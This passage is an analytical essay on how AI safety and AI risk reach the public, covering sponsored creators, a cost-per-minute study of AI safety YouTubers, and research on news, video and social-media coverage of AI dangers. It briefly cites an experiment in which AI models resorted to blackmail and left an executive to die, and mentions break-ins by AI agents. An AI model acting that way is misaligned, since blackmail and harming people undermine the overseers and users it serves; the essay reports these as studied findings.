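Creators who are independent of sponsors still need attention. Drew Spartz, whose channel AI Species covers AI safety, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that did poorly at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", citing a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was presumably the scenario in which models left an executive to die. Nobody tested the two titles side by side, so YouTube's recommendations may have changed for another reason. Still, Spartz chose the more extreme word without a client asking for it.

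### What a dollar buys

Funders naturally want to know what they get for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work this out by estimating how long people watched each channel and how much the channel had cost to run, including the creators' time. They then weighted the minutes:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

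The audience factor is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity measures how well a video explains something important, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message factor ranges from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants to send, to −1, for the opposite message.

By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video or running a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 ordinary minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10.

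Miles's channel shows where the high numbers come from. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of his videos, and that ten years of work had cost $1 million:

31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million = 31.6 minutes per dollar

They gave his audience a factor of 12, according to a creator who commented on the study. His fidelity is 1 by definition. If his message also scores 1, the result is

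31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

The audience factor is the weakest part of this calculation. Abramovitch rated Miles's viewers so highly because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few said that his videos had helped lead them into AI safety careers. But people who already follow AI safety are the most likely to remember him, and such a survey leaves out the many viewers who watched and forgot. With a factor of 3, the study's suggested value for a mainly American audience, the result falls to 95. With a factor of 1, it is 31.6, still about four times what YouTube advertising buys. The videos look like good value either way, but the claim that they are dozens of times better than advertising depends almost entirely on Abramovitch's judgement of who was watching.

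The raw data were also unreliable. The same commenter, whose own channel the study covered, said that Abramovitch and Chen had counted far too few viewing minutes for his short videos and tripled their cost. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. He had an interest in a better score, but he also pointed out errors that raised other creators' scores. The study had credited FLI's podcast with the 17 million views of FLI's whole channel, though the podcast had only about 1 million. It also assumed that people watch a third of each podcast, whereas his most popular ones averaged 12%.

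Chen also had an interest in the result. He works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and he was considering a fellowship for creators at Mox, a venue in San Francisco. Mox later advertised a paid three-month fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", promising about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. The study invites readers to replace its subjective numbers with their own, but an advertisement has no room for such a caveat.

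More basically, none of these figures measures whether anyone learned something or changed their mind. Because of the message factor, an independent creator may also feel pressure without seeing a script. If a funder most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, a video calling for a pause scores half as much as an equally good one promoting those careers. A video arguing that the danger is exaggerated could score below zero. Funders who choose projects this way, like the sponsors of promotional newsletters, don't need to ask creators to change their wording.

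The same arithmetic gives a rough test for Build American AI's $5,000 videos. If people watch 20 seconds of a 60-second video, it would need about 120,000 views to match YouTube advertising and about 474,000 to match Miles before any weighting. Nobody seems to have published the videos' view counts. The client may not have cared much about them if it mainly wanted to reach left-leaning parents who would have skipped its advertisements.

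### How the two sides compare

| Payment | Aim | Paid by | Terms | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI videos | Fewer restrictions on AI | Leading the Future's non-profit arm | $5,000 a video, scripted | Creators did not disclose the funding |
| Urban Legend posts | Mostly favourable to the industry | Mostly unknown | Fee per click or action | Rare |
| Protect What's Human posts | Stricter regulation | FLI | Fee per post, within a framework | FLI announced the campaign; labels on posts unknown |
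| FLI media grants | More content on AI risk | FLI | $100,000 a month planned | FLI describes the programme publicly |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | Belief that AI will kill everyone | Unknown | Large fee, strict script | None; she refused |

The industry's side has far more money for politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. Some of that came from Anthropic, which supports more scrutiny of AI companies, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation. Even so, FLI's ceiling of $8 million is less than 6% of what Leading the Future alone says it has raised or been promised. The safety movement's donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, but mostly on research, policy and training rather than videos. The amount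 either side has paid creators is unknown, but it is probably a small part of each side's total.

FLI has also been more open than Build American AI, because it put its name on its campaign from the first day. When WIRED asked about Build American AI's content for left-leaning audiences, a Republican operative replied. But The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which have looked hardest for hidden payments, are critics of the industry. No one seems to have searched as carefully for unlabelled posts by creators People First recruited, and Hossenfelder's offer shows that at least one client on the alarmed side wanted to stay hidden.

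Both sides adapt their messages to the audience. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such contradictory slogans make sense for donors who care mainly about how the winner will vote on AI.

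FLI's advertisements are more consistent with one another, but they contain little about the extreme risks FLI was founded to reduce. In one, about hands that "carve, shape, teach and care", FLI argues that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. ControlAI addressed those risks more directly in a collaboration it titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

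## Which safety arguments reach the public: studies of news, video and opinion

Shumer's essay, the blackmail experiment and Coxon's thread spread widely, so they are a poor guide to what people ordinarily hear about AI. Several research teams have instead sampled thousands of articles and videos. In these samples, North American newspapers are fairly wary of AI, popular videos are mostly positive about it, and both cover jobs and fakes more than extinction. Nearly all the data come from before the summer of 2026, when break-ins by AI agents and Coxon's resignation made warnings much more prominent.

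### How cautious are newspapers?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and early September 2024, of which 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 served as a comparison. These mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, as articles about Air India did.

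Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to summarize each article's moral in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They called the moral cautious if the keywords included one of 13 words such as "risk", "ethics" or "safety". North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautious moral than articles from the other regions. The North American articles also used words such as "greed" and "exploitation" unusually often, and "progress" and "cooperation" unusually rarely.

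Piper and Pearman conclude that a general negativity in North American journalism explains much of its caution about AI. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, but so were 40.8% of the comparison articles. In the other regions, the figures were 13% to 15% for AI articles and 15% to 25% for comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone, the gap in cautious morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

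Adjusting for tone can remove the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to isolate. They measured tone by asking the models how the story represented AI, so a low score may itself reflect that concern. An article warning about facial recognition, for example, would get a negative tone and a cautious moral for the same reason. It is also unclear what the models rated in articles that hardly discuss AI. North American papers may therefore express more concern about AI in particular than the 5.0 points suggest.

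The size of the gap also depends on the model used. On the same articles, GPT-4o had about half the odds of producing a cautious keyword that Gemini had, a difference nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese newspapers. The gap appeared with both models, so its direction is more reliable than its size. A cautious moral isn't necessarily alarming, since "trust" and "transparency" also count as cautious keywords.

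Other studies suggest that a newspaper's tone depends on the subject and on who is speaking. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies wrote cautiously about AI and focused on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) manually classified 498 articles about AI in companies, rating 47% positive and 32% neutral. Business stories may be more positive everywhere. The North American newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study were also fairly positive about AI in healthcare, finance and retail, and most negative about AI in politics.

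### What people see on YouTube and TikTok

In June 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall published a scan of roughly 25,000 videos, with more than 2 billion combined views, in Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*. Hall's team searched YouTube and TikTok for 2026 videos matching keywords associated with positive or negative views of AI. Software transcribed the videos, and two language models removed irrelevant ones and classified the rest by topic and by whether they embraced or opposed AI. The team checked samples by hand to set the thresholds and weighted the topics by views.

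Videos that embraced AI led by about three to one. Most had little to do with the future that AI companies describe. AI-generated memes and effects, such as dancing pandas, made up 43% of the favourable content, and career and productivity advice made up another 25%. Scientific breakthroughs, one of the companies' favourite arguments for AI, made up 1%.

The three-to-one ratio depends heavily on memes such as the panda videos. Someone who posts one has used AI to make a joke, which is weak evidence of what they think of the technology. At that ratio, favourable videos get 75 views for every 25 that critical ones get, and memes account for about 32 of the 75. Without memes, the ratio falls to 43 to 25, or about 1.7 to 1.

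A reader of the newsletter also objected that Hall classified the videos' content, not viewers' responses, so a clip with 2 million views and hundreds of comments calling it "AI slop" counts as favourable. Slightly different search keywords might also have found more critics or more fans. The scan is good evidence that people see a lot of cheerful AI content, but weak evidence that they like it.

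### Who keeps talking about AI

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) compared how supporters and opponents of AI on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, responded to the success of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They identified the two groups from "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that users share, taking 349 accounts from packs promoting AI and 588 from packs opposing it. On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value.

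The researchers separated people's direct reaction to the news from talk that spread between followers. For the direct reaction, they looked at users who followed nobody already posting about DeepSeek. Such users started posting about it at about 112 times the usual rate among supporters and 110 times among opponents, so the news itself reached both groups about equally. For the spread between followers, they borrowed a measure from the study of epidemics:

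R₀ = (rate of spread per follow link ÷ rate at which people stop posting) × connectedness of the network

Talk can grow as followers pass it on if R₀ is above 1, but it dies out without further news if R₀ is below 1. R₀ peaked at 1.81 among supporters and 1.08 among opponents. Supporters had the higher R₀ because their network was about 1.3 times as connected and talk spread along each link about 1.3 times as effectively. Their activity also peaked about a day and a half later than opponents' did.

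These estimates are rough. The groups are small, Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error, and their model counts people who return to the subject as new participants. They also counted every post containing "DeepSeek", whether it was praise or an insult. AI enthusiasts would be expected to discuss the release of a new model for longer, and a scandal might have the opposite effect. Across all the groups, mentions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, jumped when Grok 4 came out and again during a scandal over child sexual abuse material, but the researchers did not compare supporters with opponents for those events.

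Artists who reject AI were the largest AI-related group, with 2,398 accounts, but only 1.2% of them mentioned DeepSeek. In Hall's scan, by contrast, harm to artists was the biggest complaint. People can strongly oppose AI without following news about it, so a study of reactions to new models will miss much of what they say.

### Why the three pictures differ

These results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Piper and Pearman counted every article once, however many people read it, whereas Hall gave popular videos more weight. What people mostly see can differ a lot from what writers mostly produce, as in the earlier example of the ten commentators. The Bluesky study measured how long people kept mentioning one product, not tone or audience.

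News and TikTok videos also serve different purposes. Journalists look for events and disputes, so someone using ChatGPT to improve a CV is not news. The same story works well on TikTok, where viewers may want to copy it. A creator there can get more views with a joke or a practical tip than with a prediction of abundance or doom.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the medium itself matters, because it compares different media on the same subject. It covers 21,773 items about language models in health from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The discussion was mostly positive and became more so. TikTok and Reddit users wrote more about wellbeing and mental health than professionals did, but paid little attention to risks. News articles and press releases more often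 placed the subject in a wider social context. The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from what each platform rewards, since professionals and laypeople might write differently even on the same platform.

### Which dangers get covered

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the broadest count of dangers in the news. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article can report several harms. The table shows their results beside the topics of the critical videos in Hall's scan.

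| Danger | Share of news articles reporting harm, 2022–2024 | Share of critical video content, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss and other economic harm | 25.3% | 13% (jobs only) |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 19% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | 13.0% | Not listed |
| Child abuse material, other harmful content, weapons advice | 8.3% | Not listed |
| Extinction or loss of control | 7.2% | 8% |
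| Environmental harm | 1.9% | 6% |
| Harm to artists | Not given separately | 22% |

Extinction is a small topic in both columns, and an even smaller share of everything people see about AI. The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the 42,853. In the videos, 8% of the critical quarter is 2% of the total, or perhaps 40 million views. At that scale, one popular video matters a lot. The AI Species video about the blackmail experiment alone had 10 million views.

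These counts may understate how often people come across the idea. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers whose journalists commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers can pick up an existential fear from such a comparison even if the article is about something else. GPT-4o also put about 15% of harms into a clearly wrong category when checked against human coders, so the one-point difference between harmful content and extinction isn't meaningful.

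**Jobs.** Economic harm got about three and a half times as much news coverage as extinction. People in the videos often described losing their jobs and blamed specific people or groups, such as Mark Zuckerberg or "Silicon Valley tech bros". On TikTok, people worried about manual and service work as well as the office jobs that AI companies warn about.

**Bias and misuse.** *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second analysis by the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries over the same period. Among the American articles, 36.1% of those from right-leaning outlets covered discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. The two groups raised different concerns. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had shown America's founders as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against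 conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error.

The outlets were divided over misuse in a similar way. Right-leaning outlets feared that the government would use AI to censor conservatives, and left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Very few of the left-leaning articles mentioned help with biological weapons, although AI companies treat that as one of the most serious kinds of misuse.

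Harm to children must account for less than 8.3%, because the category with that share also covers hate speech, other sexual content and weapons advice. Yet it seems to be one of the most persuasive arguments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements, which contain a lot about work and little about extinction, fit these results.

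This result can be consistent with the 173 million views of Coxon's warning about extinction. A message test measures how a typical respondent reacts, but a post can reach an enormous audience if a few people share it, even if most who see it are unmoved. The test also took place before the break-ins of summer 2026, and polls after the thread suggested that more people had come to see AI as important. Older opinion research doesn't help much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 sources on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies.

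Company leaders who warn about AI also got less attention in 2025 than the argument over their motives might suggest. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), based on 12,000 articles from that year analysed by the media-monitoring firm Carma, reports that Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic 4%. These figures predate Mythos, and the shares have probably changed since.

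### Evaluation and oversight

No one seems to have counted how often the public hears about technical safety questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous behaviour or check what an AI agent has done. Allaham and colleagues had categories for AI governance and for failures of AI systems, but left both out of their results because GPT-4o did not recognise them reliably enough. Their six-country analysis does include "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which 20% of the American articles covered. Under that label, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, and right-leaning outlets about AI wiping out humanity. Articles on either subject can leave out how anyone would find out whether a model is safe.

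The limited evidence suggests that such explanations are rare and unpopular. Zhou and colleagues found that people writing about AI in health hardly ever explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up facts, which is the main reason it makes things up. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), a study of YouTube, links technical vocabulary and speculation about the future to channels with fewer subscribers. Immediate, tangible concerns appealed to a broader audience. Small channels may choose more technical subjects, so this doesn't show that a popular creator would lose viewers by explaining an evaluation.

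The public does hear a simpler version of the governance question. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identifies three main debates, about how developers build AI, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it. The third is largely about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. People can take a side without knowing what an evaluation is, but a government that wanted to slow AI down would need evaluations to decide when to stop and when to continue.

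People care about human oversight of decisions that affect them. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after it. When asked who should make various decisions, 26% in the second survey favored leaving them entirely to humans, up from 18% in the first. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Reporting on how well human control works may find an audience if journalists start from a medical or hiring decision instead of a benchmark.

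### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings object less to the claim itself than to the attention it takes up. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further than the editorial, citing Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff to argue that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. If that is right, attention to extinction does harm even when the warning is sincere.

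In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with Americans and Britons, with 10,800 participants in total. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

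The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points, though there were only weak signs of this in the third. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

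The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment found an increase of 0.11. Its reported p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. The third experiment's result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and had each participant rate every statement in a category instead of one picked at random.

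Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. But the critics' claim is mostly about scarce things, such as front-page space and a parliamentary committee's time. Participants can give every danger ten out of ten, so rating them doesn't require a choice. The researchers also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. A single sitting also can't show how reading about extinction every week for a year affects people.

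News outlets have given AI more space, so coverage of extinction can grow without reducing the number of articles about jobs. Baumann and colleagues report that AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled during the boom in generative AI. If a newspaper went from 100 articles about AI a year to 300, and coverage of extinction pushed the share about jobs down from 30% to 25%, the number of articles about jobs would still rise from 30 to 75.

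Allaham and colleagues' figures also limit how much coverage of extinction can have displaced coverage of present harms. Even if each of the 1,180 articles mentioning extinction had replaced one about a present harm, their absence would have meant only about 8% more articles about present harms. That calculation gives every article equal weight, so it can't rule out that articles mentioning extinction took the most prominent places.

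Crowding out is more plausible in politics, because extinction has received far more attention from governments than its share of the news would suggest. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A government can hold only a few such summits, and officials could have put other subjects on each agenda. Swiss members of parliament raised AI much more often as news coverage grew, but Baumann and colleagues did not break those interventions down by subject. A proper test would compare the hours that legislators spent on discrimination, child safety and jobs before and after a surge of interest in extinction. The weeks around Coxon's thread would be a good place to start, since parliamentary records are public and the surge can be dated to the minute.
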